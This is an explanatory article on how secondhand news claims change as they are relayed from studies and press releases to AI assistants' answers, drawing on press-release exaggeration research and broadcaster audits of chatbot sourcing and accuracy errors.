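# How AI assistants should convey the evidential status of secondhand news claims

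## What the evidential status of a news claim is

The evidential status of a news claim is where the claim came from, how it may have changed as it was passed along, and how likely it is to be true. Newspaper readers pick up some of this from bylines, from phrases such as "police said", and from knowing the paper. Someone who asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about the news gets a few paragraphs in a uniform tone, perhaps with links. The assistant is repeating what others have published, and often they were repeating someone else. Unless the assistant explains how strong the evidence is, the reader has little basis for judging the claim.

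Only a minority of people get news from AI chatbots, but the share is growing. The Reuters Institute, an Oxford research centre, surveyed about 97,500 people in 48 markets for its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Ten percent used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 16% among people under 35 and 4% in the UK, the lowest of any market. The institute's companion chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that just 1% of respondents named AI as their main source of news. However, a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is, so many users already want to know about evidential status.

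The evidence for the United States is less clear. The Reuters Institute found no rise there over the year, but *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports Pew Research Center figures showing that 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. The two surveys worded the question differently and ran months apart, which may fully explain the disagreement. Many more people see AI answers without seeking them out. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57% of respondents in a multi-country survey had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week. That figure does not measure news use, because it covers searches of every kind and Google withholds its AI summaries from many breaking-news searches.

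### One claim, from study to answer

In an invented example, university researchers find that people who walk in the evening sleep longer than people who don't. The study is observational, meaning that the researchers recorded what people already did and assigned nobody to walk, so they can't tell whether walking lengthens sleep or people who sleep well have more energy to walk. The *origin* of a claim is the document or person it first came from, which here is the researchers' paper. In another story it might be a court filing, a company announcement or a witness.

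The university's press office issues a release stating that walking improves sleep. A news agency, a business that supplies stories to other outlets, rewrites the release. Fourteen news sites run the agency's story. An agency story republished by client outlets is called *wire copy*. Then an *aggregator*, a site or service that republishes or summarises others' reporting, gives the story the headline "An evening walk cures insomnia". A user sees the headline and asks an assistant whether it is true.

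Every party that passes the claim on is a *relay*. The press office, the agency, the fourteen sites and the aggregator are all relays, and so is the assistant once it answers. The claim's *provenance* is its whole path from origin to reader.

The press office and the aggregator both distorted the finding. The press office presented a difference between two groups of people as an effect of walking. The aggregator changed "improves" to "cures" and added insomnia, a disorder that the researchers had not studied. The fourteen sites repeated the claim without changing or checking it, yet they would make up most of the search results for it. None of this required anyone to lie, but the user still ended up with a claim that the researchers never made.

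### Three questions behind "reportedly"

Suppose the assistant replies that evening walks reportedly cure insomnia. It is hard to call the sentence false, since somebody did report it. But the adverb runs together three questions with different answers:

1. Did anyone say this, and if so, who?
2. Does the relayed version match its origin?
3. Is the origin right?

The walking claim came from the aggregator. Nobody at the university wrote that walking cures anything, so an assistant that attributed that claim to the university would be wrong even if it linked to the university's own page.

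AI assistants sometimes attribute claims to the wrong source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) categorizes the errors that journalists at 22 public service broadcasters found in mid-2025 when they evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In one answer, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, although the criticism was not SVT's own. In another, Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" above casualty figures from the Myanmar earthquake, but RTBF, a Belgian broadcaster, had taken its articles almost entirely from news agencies and named the agency in the byline.

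Checking whether a relayed claim matches its origin means comparing two texts, and small differences in wording matter. Asked about the French politician Marine Le Pen, ChatGPT described her likely successor as lacking "experience", but the cited article said "preparation". The comparison also has to go back to the original statement. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as speaking of a "stupid trade war", but his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had already printed the shorter phrase, so ChatGPT's misquotation was probably an accurate copy of theirs.

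The press release for the research is less precise than the research. Yezza and colleagues report that 45% of answers had a significant issue "of some form", which can mean poor sourcing or missing context. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which coordinated the study, published the release as *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). The release's title gives 45% as the share of answers that misrepresent the news.

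A figure from the Reuters Institute's survey was misrepresented more seriously. The institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through from a chatbot's answer to the original news source. In its chapter on chatbots, 4% of all respondents, most of whom never use a chatbot for news, say they always or often do. Among people who do use one for news, the institute's overview gives 42%. The two figures are consistent because 9% of respondents in those markets use chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is just under 4%.

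*More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, on the technology site The Decoder, correctly stated in its body what the 4% was a share of. But in its key points, "only 4 percent" directly follows a figure for "active users", so most readers would take it as a share of users too. *Reuters Report Shows Slow Adoption of AI News Chatbots*, on the aggregator Ground News, then repeated the 4% without saying what it was a share of. One version of the summary on that page also turned the rise from 7% to 10% into "an increase of 7 per cent". Although the 4% itself never changed, a reader of that page would conclude that chatbot users hardly ever check a source, when about ten times as many, roughly four in ten, say they often do. They may overstate how often they check, as the institute warns of all such answers.

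An accurately relayed claim can still be wrong if its origin is wrong. Copilot told a Canadian evaluator that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join, accurately citing a 2023 story from the broadcaster CBC. Sweden joined in 2024, which brought the alliance to 32 members. An evaluator who compared the answer only with its source would have passed it. This is why Yezza and colleagues define accuracy both against the known facts and against the cited source, and list fabricated facts separately from unfaithful relaying.

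A headline can also misreport a study and still be close to the truth. In the invented story, evening walks might in fact help people with insomnia. The aggregator's headline would then be nearly right by luck, though the study would still be no evidence for it. An assistant that found the headline distorted the study would have reason to set the headline aside, but not to tell the user that walking does nothing.

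### Confidence as a number

An assistant can often find out who said something, and whether later reports changed it, by opening the documents. But it can usually be only more or less confident that the original source is right. The standard test of such confidence is *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often claims stated with that confidence prove true. If an assistant marks 100 news claims as 80% likely and about 80 turn out to be true, it is well calibrated at that level. It is overconfident if only 60 are true and underconfident if 95 are, in which case it leads readers to doubt claims they could have relied on.

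Calibration can be judged only across many claims, because a claim stated at 80% that proves false may be one of the 20% expected to be false. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is calculated for each claim separately. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. An assistant that states 80% for a claim scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim proves true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it proves false.

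Averaged over many claims, the Brier score, where lower is better, reflects how well an assistant separates firm claims from shaky ones, which calibration alone does not. Suppose that eight claims out of ten prove true. An assistant that states 80% for every claim is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.16. Another assistant, which has looked into the sources, states 100% for five claims, all of which prove true, and 60% for the other five, of which three do. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it averages 0.12. The first assistant's 80% was accurate for the batch as a whole but gave no help in choosing between any two claims in it. Stating 100% for all ten would have scored 0.20.

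Bluffing also doesn't improve an assistant's expected Brier score. If a claim's real chance of being true is *p* and the assistant states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The assistant can only influence the first term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Overstating and understating *p* by the same amount worsen the expected score equally.

Two things limit how far this applies to news. A confidence estimate can be scored only after someone establishes the outcome. That is easy for the date of an election, but whether walking improves sleep may stay unresolved for decades. The number also has to refer to a specific claim. An assistant could be nearly certain that the university issued its release, fairly sure that the walkers in the study slept longer, and very doubtful about a cure for insomnia. If it answers the user's question with "I'm 90% confident", it could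 be referring to any of these.

### Hedges, caveats and attributions

Most answers about the news contain no numbers, so writers convey evidential status in words. They have three ways of doing this, which people tend to treat as interchangeable forms of caution.

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers the stated confidence in a claim, such as "may" in "evening walks may lengthen sleep." A *caveat* states a limitation of the evidence, such as "the researchers didn't assign anyone to walk, so the difference in sleep could have another cause." An *attribution* names whoever makes the claim, as in "the university says that walking improves sleep."

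Hedges, caveats and attributions each leave something out. A hedge signals lower confidence but gives no reason for it. A caveat gives the reason but leaves the reader to work out how much it matters, which is difficult for anyone who doesn't know whether an observational design is a minor limitation or a serious problem. An attribution shows who is responsible for the claim, but it need not lower confidence. "The university says" may well make the claim sound stronger to a reader who trusts universities.

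The toolkit from Yezza and colleagues includes answers that lacked one of the three, where neither of the other two could have replaced it. When Copilot explained how Donald Trump's administration had calculated its tariffs, it stated that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. That was the White House's account, and several economists had refuted it. This is called *attribution drift*, in which one party's claim loses its attribution when it is relayed and then reads as fact. A hedge such as "The tariffs are probably equivalent" would not have fixed the problem, because it would have presented the White House's position as Copilot's own estimate.

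Another answer, from ChatGPT, left out a caveat. It stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, but according to the cited source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data for a verdict. A reader would get nearly the opposite impression from the answer, which implies a share of 11%, when the share among events with enough data was 86%. Adding "may have" before "intensified" would not have corrected the 11%, and naming the researchers would have made things worse because they would have appeared to endorse it.

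Missing hedges are harder to prove, because the evaluator has to judge how much confidence the facts warranted. When asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, Perplexity answered that he was "not only starting" one but had already escalated it. A Spanish evaluator marked the answer down because they thought its tone was more certain than the facts allowed. Other readers in 2025 might have found the wording fair. Under the toolkit, an assistant should convey "the level of certainty that is warranted", so it can fail by hedging too much as well as too little.

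"Reportedly" attributes a claim without naming a source, lowers confidence in it by an unspecified amount, and gives no reason for doubt. It also casts needless doubt on well-supported claims. An assistant that wrote in 2026 that Sweden had reportedly joined NATO would be casting doubt on a fact that any reader can quickly confirm. If the next sentence used the same word for a claim about evening walks and insomnia, the reader would have no way to tell the two cases apart.

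## How claims change between a study or announcement and the news

In the invented story about evening walks, the press office presented an association as an effect before any journalist saw the research. Errors in real health news often start in the press release too. Much of the evidence comes from a group at Cardiff University that spent several years comparing scientific papers with the press releases and news stories about them.

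### Exaggeration that starts in the press release

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected the 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 about health-related studies, along with the studies and 668 news stories. Coders then looked for claims that went further than the original study: more direct advice, stronger causal claims from observational research, and conclusions about people drawn from work on animals, cells or simulations.

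To compare causal claims, the coders placed each one on a seven-step scale, which the paper illustrates with wine and cancer:

1. No statement about a relationship
2. A statement that there is no relationship
3. Correlational: "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates"
4. Ambiguous: "drinking wine linked to cancer risk"
5. Conditional: "drinking wine might increase cancer risk"
6. Can cause: "drinking wine can increase cancer risk"
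7. Unconditional: "drinking wine increases cancer risk"

The researchers compared the strongest wording in the paper's abstract and discussion with the headline and first two sentences of each release and story, because news writers put their main claims there. They counted a release as exaggerated if its claim ranked above the paper's. The walking study would be at step 3 and the university's release about it at step 7.

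The group repeated the exercise twice. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from eight journals, including *Nature* and *The Lancet*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) was a replication that examined 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 by the same 20 universities.

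| Releases from | Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases with it | Share of news with it, if the release had it | Share of news with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Universities, 2011 | Causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Universities, 2011 | Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| Journals, 2011 | Causal claim | 21% | 80% | 26% |
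| Journals, 2011 | Animals to humans | 11% | too few | too few |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Causal claim | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Animals to humans | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The link between press releases and news is about equally strong for causal claims in all three samples, so the figures for causal claims are the ones to rely on. Based on the 2011 university rates, about seven in ten news stories that overstated a causal claim followed a press release that had already overstated it.

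The figures on exaggerated advice are much less reliable. In the replication, news stories were no more likely to exaggerate advice when the press release had done so. Bratton and colleagues suspect the problem is their definition of exaggeration. Under their coding rules, a press release about a study on the benefits of chocolate counts as exaggerating advice if it adds a warning not to overindulge.

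The fall in animal findings presented as human ones is probably due to an agreement to be open about animal research, which most of these universities signed from May 2014. Researchers and press officers had told the group that they sometimes avoided mentioning animals so as not to reveal where the animal laboratories were.

The 2014 figure for exaggerated advice in press releases is easy to misquote. The abstract gives it as 40%, but that is 85 of the 213 releases for which the paper, the release or a news story offered advice the coders could judge. As a share of all 462 releases, it would be 18%.

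The other result is an odds ratio of 20 for causal claims. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 81% corresponds to odds of about 4.3 and 18% to odds of about 0.2. The European Science-Media Hub, a European Parliament service, misreported this ratio in an article warning about exaggeration in science news. It said news stories were "20 times more likely" to contain hype after a hyped release, but 81% is four and a half times 18%.

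Press officers aren't solely to blame for exaggerated releases. Scientists usually help draft university releases and have to approve them, and in a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number admitted that their own releases were exaggerated. Journal releases were less exaggerated, even though journals involve authors less. So an assistant shouldn't assume that a researcher's involvement in a release makes it accurate.

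Journalists also add some exaggeration, as the last column of the table shows. The European Science-Media Hub cites a study in which only about 7% of British and Dutch news articles about research quoted an independent expert. Articles without such a quote were more likely to exaggerate.

### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

The Cardiff studies found little sign that exaggerating in a press release helps research get into the news. Among the 2011 university releases on observational research, 57% of those with an exaggerated causal claim got coverage, compared with 50% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but its confidence interval ran from 9 points lower to 22 points higher, so the study could not rule out a benefit large enough to give press officers a motive to exaggerate.

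Journal press releases with exaggerated causal claims got more news coverage than those without (66% against 49%), but those with exaggerated advice got less (34% against 53%). In the 2014–15 university sample, coverage was almost the same with and without exaggerated causal claims (57% and 56%).

The best evidence that exaggeration helps a press release get coverage comes from a study by Schat and colleagues of 129 Dutch university releases, as described by Bratton and colleagues. The exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 2.04. But Bratton and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bott and colleagues in which trainee journalists chose between releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither had a detectable effect on the trainees' choices, which they said they based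 mostly on the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. Trainees in an experiment may not choose as busy editors do, but the experiment isolates the effect of wording, which a count of published releases can't do.

Whether a paper has a press release may affect its news coverage more than how strongly the release is worded. *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research* (2025) reports that 70% of archaeology papers with a release on EurekAlert!, a US distribution service, got US news coverage, compared with 22% of papers without one. Some of that gap must come from institutions promoting the papers they already thought newsworthy.

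Caveats don't seem to make journalists less likely to cover a study. Sumner and colleagues pooled 996 university and journal press releases from 2011. Only 14% of those on observational research included a caveat about the causal claim. The releases with a caveat got more coverage than those without (63% against 47%), though they may have differed in other ways. When the release had a caveat, 46% of the news stories had one too, compared with 10% when it didn't.

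By the same figures, more than half of the stories left out a caveat even when the release had included one. An assistant that reads only the news story will therefore often miss a warning that was in the release. The researchers also found no association between caveats and exaggeration, so a caveat doesn't show that a release is careful. A release may overstate its finding in the headline and qualify it further down.

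### A trial that altered press releases

Like the research that the news was overstating, these comparisons are only observational. An exciting paper could lead press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with a randomised trial.

Nine UK press offices sent researchers 312 releases before issuing them. For some, chosen at random, the researchers suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, which for observational studies meant wording such as "may" or "linked". For others, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases received both suggestions, and a control group received only an irrelevant one, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". The press offices were free to refuse. Coders who didn't know which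 suggestions each release had received then read 2,257 news stories.

When press releases were compared by their randomly assigned group, the news coverage hardly differed. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases where the team had tried to align the release with the evidence and in 52% where it had not, a small but statistically significant difference. The main claims in the stories matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of cases, and 15% and 10% of stories included a statement about causation. Both of these differences could be due to chance.

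The gaps were much wider when the team sorted releases by their final content. Headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories after an aligned release and 32% after a misaligned one. A fifth of stories included a statement about causation if the release did, and under 1% if it didn't. But sorting the releases this way discards the randomisation, so other differences between them could explain the gaps, which is the problem the trial was meant to solve.

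The trial was a weak test of whether press releases shape the news, because many press offices had already become more careful. Among releases on observational studies, 70% of headlines were cautious without the intervention and 76% with it, a difference too small to change the news much. The statements about causation provide a better test. The intervention raised the share of releases with such a statement by 23 points, from 17% to 40%. If a fifth of the stories about those extra releases repeated the statement, the news should differ by 4 to 5 points, and the trial found a difference of 5. The randomised result is therefore about the size we would expect if releases shape the news, but it is also compatible with no effect.

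The trial also found no loss of coverage. Fifty-five percent of releases made the news whether or not the team had tried to align their claims with the evidence.

Press offices have become more cautious, which is a reason not to treat any of these rates as fixed. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) compared releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015, just after the original Cardiff study came out. The share with causal overstatements fell from 28% to 13%. They used a simpler scale that counts only "can cause" and stronger wording as overstatement, because readers don't consistently rank "might", "linked to" and "associated with" against one another.

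The 2011 rate was 19% on a similar scale, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. The researchers were also measuring the apparent influence of their own paper, and they say that other causes could explain the fall. The link between press releases and news was as strong in 2015 as in 2014.

### When the paper itself overstates the finding

Except for the trial, which judged wording by the study's design, the Cardiff studies measure exaggeration against the peer-reviewed paper's claims. A press release that repeats a causal claim the paper's data can't support therefore doesn't count as exaggerated. Bratton and colleagues estimate that 40% of the 168 papers with correlational evidence in their 2014–15 sample already made causal claims.

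Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, looked for "spin" in the papers reporting 70 randomised trials of medical treatments, and in the press releases and news coverage that followed. They define spin as reporting that emphasises the benefit of the treatment, whether or not anyone intended it. Because randomised trials can support causal claims, the spin took forms other than overstating causation. The most common was ignoring that the treatment had made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome.

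The study found spin in the abstract's conclusions for 40% of the trials, in 47% of the press releases, and in 51% of the news items about the 41 trials that made the news. Most of the spin started in the abstract. When the abstract contained spin, 26 of 28 press releases did too, compared with 7 of 42 when it did not.

The spin in the press releases probably changed what readers concluded. Reviewers who read the full papers judged the treatment beneficial in 54% of the trials, while reviewers who read only the releases did so in 79%. The sample was small, and the coders agreed only moderately on what counted as spin.

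Sumner's group traced most exaggeration to the press release, while Yavchitz's group traced it to the abstract. The two results are compatible because Sumner's method can't detect exaggeration that is already in the paper. If a news story matches the abstract, an assistant can therefore conclude only that the claim was passed on accurately. The results for the trial's main outcome are a better check on the claim than the authors' summary.

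Spin may be even more common in the stories news aggregators show. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health News* (Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues, 2015) found at least one instance of spin in 88% of 130 items from the health section of Google News. The study did not establish whether the spin came from the papers or the journalists.

### Error rates in general news

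A story about a council meeting can't be checked against a scientific paper, so researchers have mostly asked the people named in such stories to mark the errors, a method Mitchell Charnley introduced in 1936. In the largest survey of this kind, which Scott Maier conducted across 14 US newspapers, the people quoted reviewed 3,287 stories and found factual errors in 48% of them. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) used the same method and found factual errors in 60% of Swiss newspaper stories and 52% of Italian ones, though only 15% of the Italians replied.

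Maier's survey is also cited with a figure of 61%. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain in a book chapter that this figure includes subjective errors, such as a sensational tone or a missing fact that the person quoted considered essential. The journalism researcher Jonathan Stray reproduces Maier's table of eight US surveys between 1936 and 2005, in which the share of stories with errors ranges from 41% to 61%. The 2005 figure is the highest, but the figure from a 1968 survey was already 60%, so the table is weak evidence that newspapers were becoming less accurate.

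These rates are less alarming than they sound. The most common factual errors in the US stories were misquotations (21% of stories) and inaccurate headlines (15%), and people rated the factual errors 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The rates also reflect only one side's account, and someone who dislikes how they come across in a story may well call it distorted. In *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast also asked the reporters, who disputed most of the errors that the people quoted had alleged.

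The American, Swiss and Italian figures also leave out stories from news agencies, which supply much of what an assistant finds. Porlezza and colleagues cite two German studies of agency news. In one, most factual errors in agency stories were already in the press releases the agencies used. In the other, about 90% of agency news was correct, but newspapers repeated the remaining errors without fixing them. Both results fit the pattern in health news, where errors enter early and later reports mostly repeat them.

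Newspapers seldom correct their errors. Slate reported on a study by Maier in which people quoted in the news found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of those stories, less than 2%. If an assistant finds no correction attached to a story, that is almost no evidence that the story is accurate.

### Recent studies and other fields

Most of the detailed evidence concerns British health news from 2011 to 2017. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover other subjects and countries, but their measures are cruder or less comparable.

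*Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (Eagle and Sherry, 2026) examined 61 press releases, mostly American, about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head. Of these, 39 (64%) used stronger causal language than the papers' abstracts. That is about double the Cardiff rate, but the two numbers measure different things.

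Eagle and Sherry gave each causal term in a text 0, 1 or 2 points and took the average. Their word list gives "increase" 2 points and "risk" 1, and omits "might", so "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" would both score 1.5, although they are two steps apart on the Cardiff scale. The study is reasonable evidence that the releases leaned towards causal language, but it doesn't give a reliable count of how many made a claim that the paper didn't.

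Albergaria, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere*, compared research papers, press releases and newspaper stories from five countries over almost three decades. Speculation and promises were more frequent in the press releases and newspaper stories than in the research papers. Journalists often did not attribute them to any scientist, which shows that attribution drift also occurs outside politics and health.

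Releases sometimes understate findings too. Using their own measure, Eagle and Sherry classed eight of the 61 releases as markedly more cautious than the abstract. In Yavchitz and colleagues' study, reviewers who read only the release underestimated the treatment's benefit in three of 70 cases. An assistant that automatically discounted every release would sometimes understate a finding even more than the release did.

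Researchers have studied company announcements less systematically. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026), a review, warns that when drug makers emphasise relative benefits, journalists may do the same. If a drug reduces a risk from 2% to 1%, the company can accurately say in a press release that it halves the risk, without mentioning that 99 in 100 patients would see no difference. The Cardiff scale would not register this omission, because the causal claim is sound.

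There is even less evidence of this kind for political and crime reporting. Surveys of people quoted in the news cover some of this reporting, but they don't show at which step an error entered. Nobody has established how often police statements go beyond the evidence behind them, so an assistant that applied the 33% figure for university press releases to police statements would be guessing.

The same goes for text written with AI. *LLMs as Science Journalists* (2026) describes language models that help early-career researchers publicise their work. One of its automated scoring prompts grades a press release on how well it relates the study to earlier research and highlights what is new. A release could get full marks on that criterion and still present an association as a cause. There seem to be no published exaggeration rates for AI-written releases or news stories to compare with the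 Cardiff figures.

### Types of distortion

The best-measured distortions are changes in how strongly a claim asserts causation and which species it covers, but an assistant comparing a story with its source should also check whether the population, certainty or caveats have changed. A change of population is easy to overlook because it may involve only a change of tense. Changing "walkers slept longer" to "walkers sleep longer," for example, makes a finding about the people in a study sound true of walkers in general. In an experiment in *Generics in science communication* (2026), participants judged such present-tense conclusions to apply more widely than past-tense or hedged ones.

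The stated certainty of a claim can change even when the claim isn't causal. In 2023, astronomers reported weak signs that the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b contains a molecule associated with life on Earth. As Albergaria and colleagues recount, the paper speculated about "possible evidence of life". The BBC's headline kept the word "possible", but its reporter's social media post left it out.

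One sentence can combine several distortions. The niacin example below, from the European Science-Media Hub, applies a finding in mice to people and also turns it into advice. The advice was potentially harmful because too much niacin can hurt a mother and her unborn baby. The examples about walking are invented.

| Distortion | At the origin | As relayed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal strength | People who walk in the evening sleep longer. | Evening walks lengthen sleep. |
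| Species | Researchers tested niacin against birth defects in mice. | Pregnant women should take niacin. |
| Population | Among 200 retired nurses, evening walkers slept longer. | Evening walkers sleep longer. |
| Certainty | "possible evidence of life" | "new tantalizing evidence of life" |
| Dropped caveat | Walkers slept longer, but the researchers assigned nobody to walk, so the difference could have another cause. | Walkers slept longer. |

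## What AI assistants do to the news claims they relay

An AI assistant is usually the last to relay a claim before it reaches the reader, so nobody corrects what it changes. It also selects, condenses and credits the sources, tasks that earlier relays divide among themselves. Researchers have found errors at each of these steps. Most of the detailed studies date from 2025 and tested models that have since been replaced, so their error rates probably no longer hold. But tests from the second half of 2026 still found some of the same faults.

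### The broadcasters' study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) gives the full results of one of the largest studies of its kind, conducted by 22 public service broadcasters and led by the BBC and the EBU. In May and June 2025, staff in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Then 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They marked an issue as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

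Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), which covers links that don't support the claim as well as answers with no links at all. Accuracy came next (20%), then missing context (14%). The EBU's counts for each assistant give these shares:

| Significant issue with | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
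| Anything | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Facts, apart from quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Quotations, in answers that had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems. Without it, the overall figure would be 18% instead of 31%. The broadcasters' wording may be partly to blame, because they began each question with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible." Gemini often responded by writing "according to" the broadcaster without linking to any of the broadcaster's work. In 54% of Gemini's answers, a claim about sources was wrong or impossible to verify, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. Such claims might have been less common without that request.

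Gemini's answers were harder to check than the other assistants' but slightly more accurate, so an assistant's sourcing and accuracy need separate tests.

The 45% also depends on the mix of questions. 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters had to choose their questions well in advance, which excluded most breaking stories, and assistants tend to do worse on those.

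The broadcasters had a stake in the result. Their journalists graded how AI products treated their employers' work, and the report recommends that regulators consider making that work more prominent. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, was suing ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names prevented graders from favouring one over another, but they could still have been harsh on all four. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and the EBU thinks differences in grading probably explain some of that variation. The report includes no response from the AI companies.

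At the time, ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity didn't show which model they used. ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5 by October 2025. Assistants were improving even before that. In the BBC's part of the data, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, though both samples were small (362 and 237 answers) and the earlier round tested mostly paid versions.

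### Crediting the wrong source

Perplexity credited the broadcaster RTBF with casualty figures that came from news agencies. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* lists this kind of error as a separate category. RTBF's evaluator said that assistants often presented material from the agencies AFP and Belga as RTBF's original reporting, though nobody counted how often. The error matters most when an assistant credits several outlets that all ran the same agency story, because the reader will take them for separate reports.

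Assistants also attributed interviewees' views to the outlets that interviewed them. Copilot attributed a finding about climate change and the Los Angeles fires to "an analysis by ZDFheute", part of the German broadcaster ZDF, but the finding came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with a financial economist's opinion that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia. In both cases, a reader would judge the claim by the reputation of a newsroom that had only reported it.

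Sometimes readers could not trace a claim to its original source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied partly on a Wikipedia page that attributed its claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. The same answer presented a satirical radio segment as news and linked it to an unrelated video from another publisher. On the same question, Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, treated the lack of coverage as a denial, and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not made the salute.

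Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, tested only whether AI search tools could find the origin of a text. Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave eight tools an excerpt from each article. The tools had to name the headline, publisher and date and supply the link. This should have been easy, because the researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results.

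The Tow Center tested ChatGPT Search, Copilot, DeepSeek Search, Gemini, Grok-2, Grok-3 and two versions of Perplexity, all since updated. The tools invented links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles instead of the originals. They seldom declined to answer when they couldn't identify the article, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. A licensing deal between the publisher and the AI company did not guarantee a correct citation. The Tow Center studies journalism and writes largely for journalists, who have reason to care about credit for their work, but checking whether a link leads to the right article leaves little room for bias.

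A more recent figure suggests that unsupported claims are still common. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis on AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. About one in nine claims had no support in the cited sources. Only a small fraction of these were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages.

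### Opinions that turn into facts

The broadcasters' study covers attribution drift under the heading of opinion and fact. In one case, Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". This was the opinion of a politician, Alexandr Vondra, in an interview that Copilot used as its source.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) found the same fault when the tools didn't have to search. The researchers collected 300 documents about the US effort to ban TikTok, nearly all of them news articles and legal documents. They gave 10, 100 or all 300 to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites them. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. The researchers then asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to specific testimony with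 page numbers.

One author checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence and found unsupported statements in 12 of them. Few involved invented names or numbers. More often, a tool stated somebody's claim as fact. For example, one turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Sometimes a tool kept a hedge but dropped the attribution, as in "is seen as", which doesn't tell the reader who sees it that way. The tools also described documents in ways the text didn't support, such as calling an article "written for a general audience".

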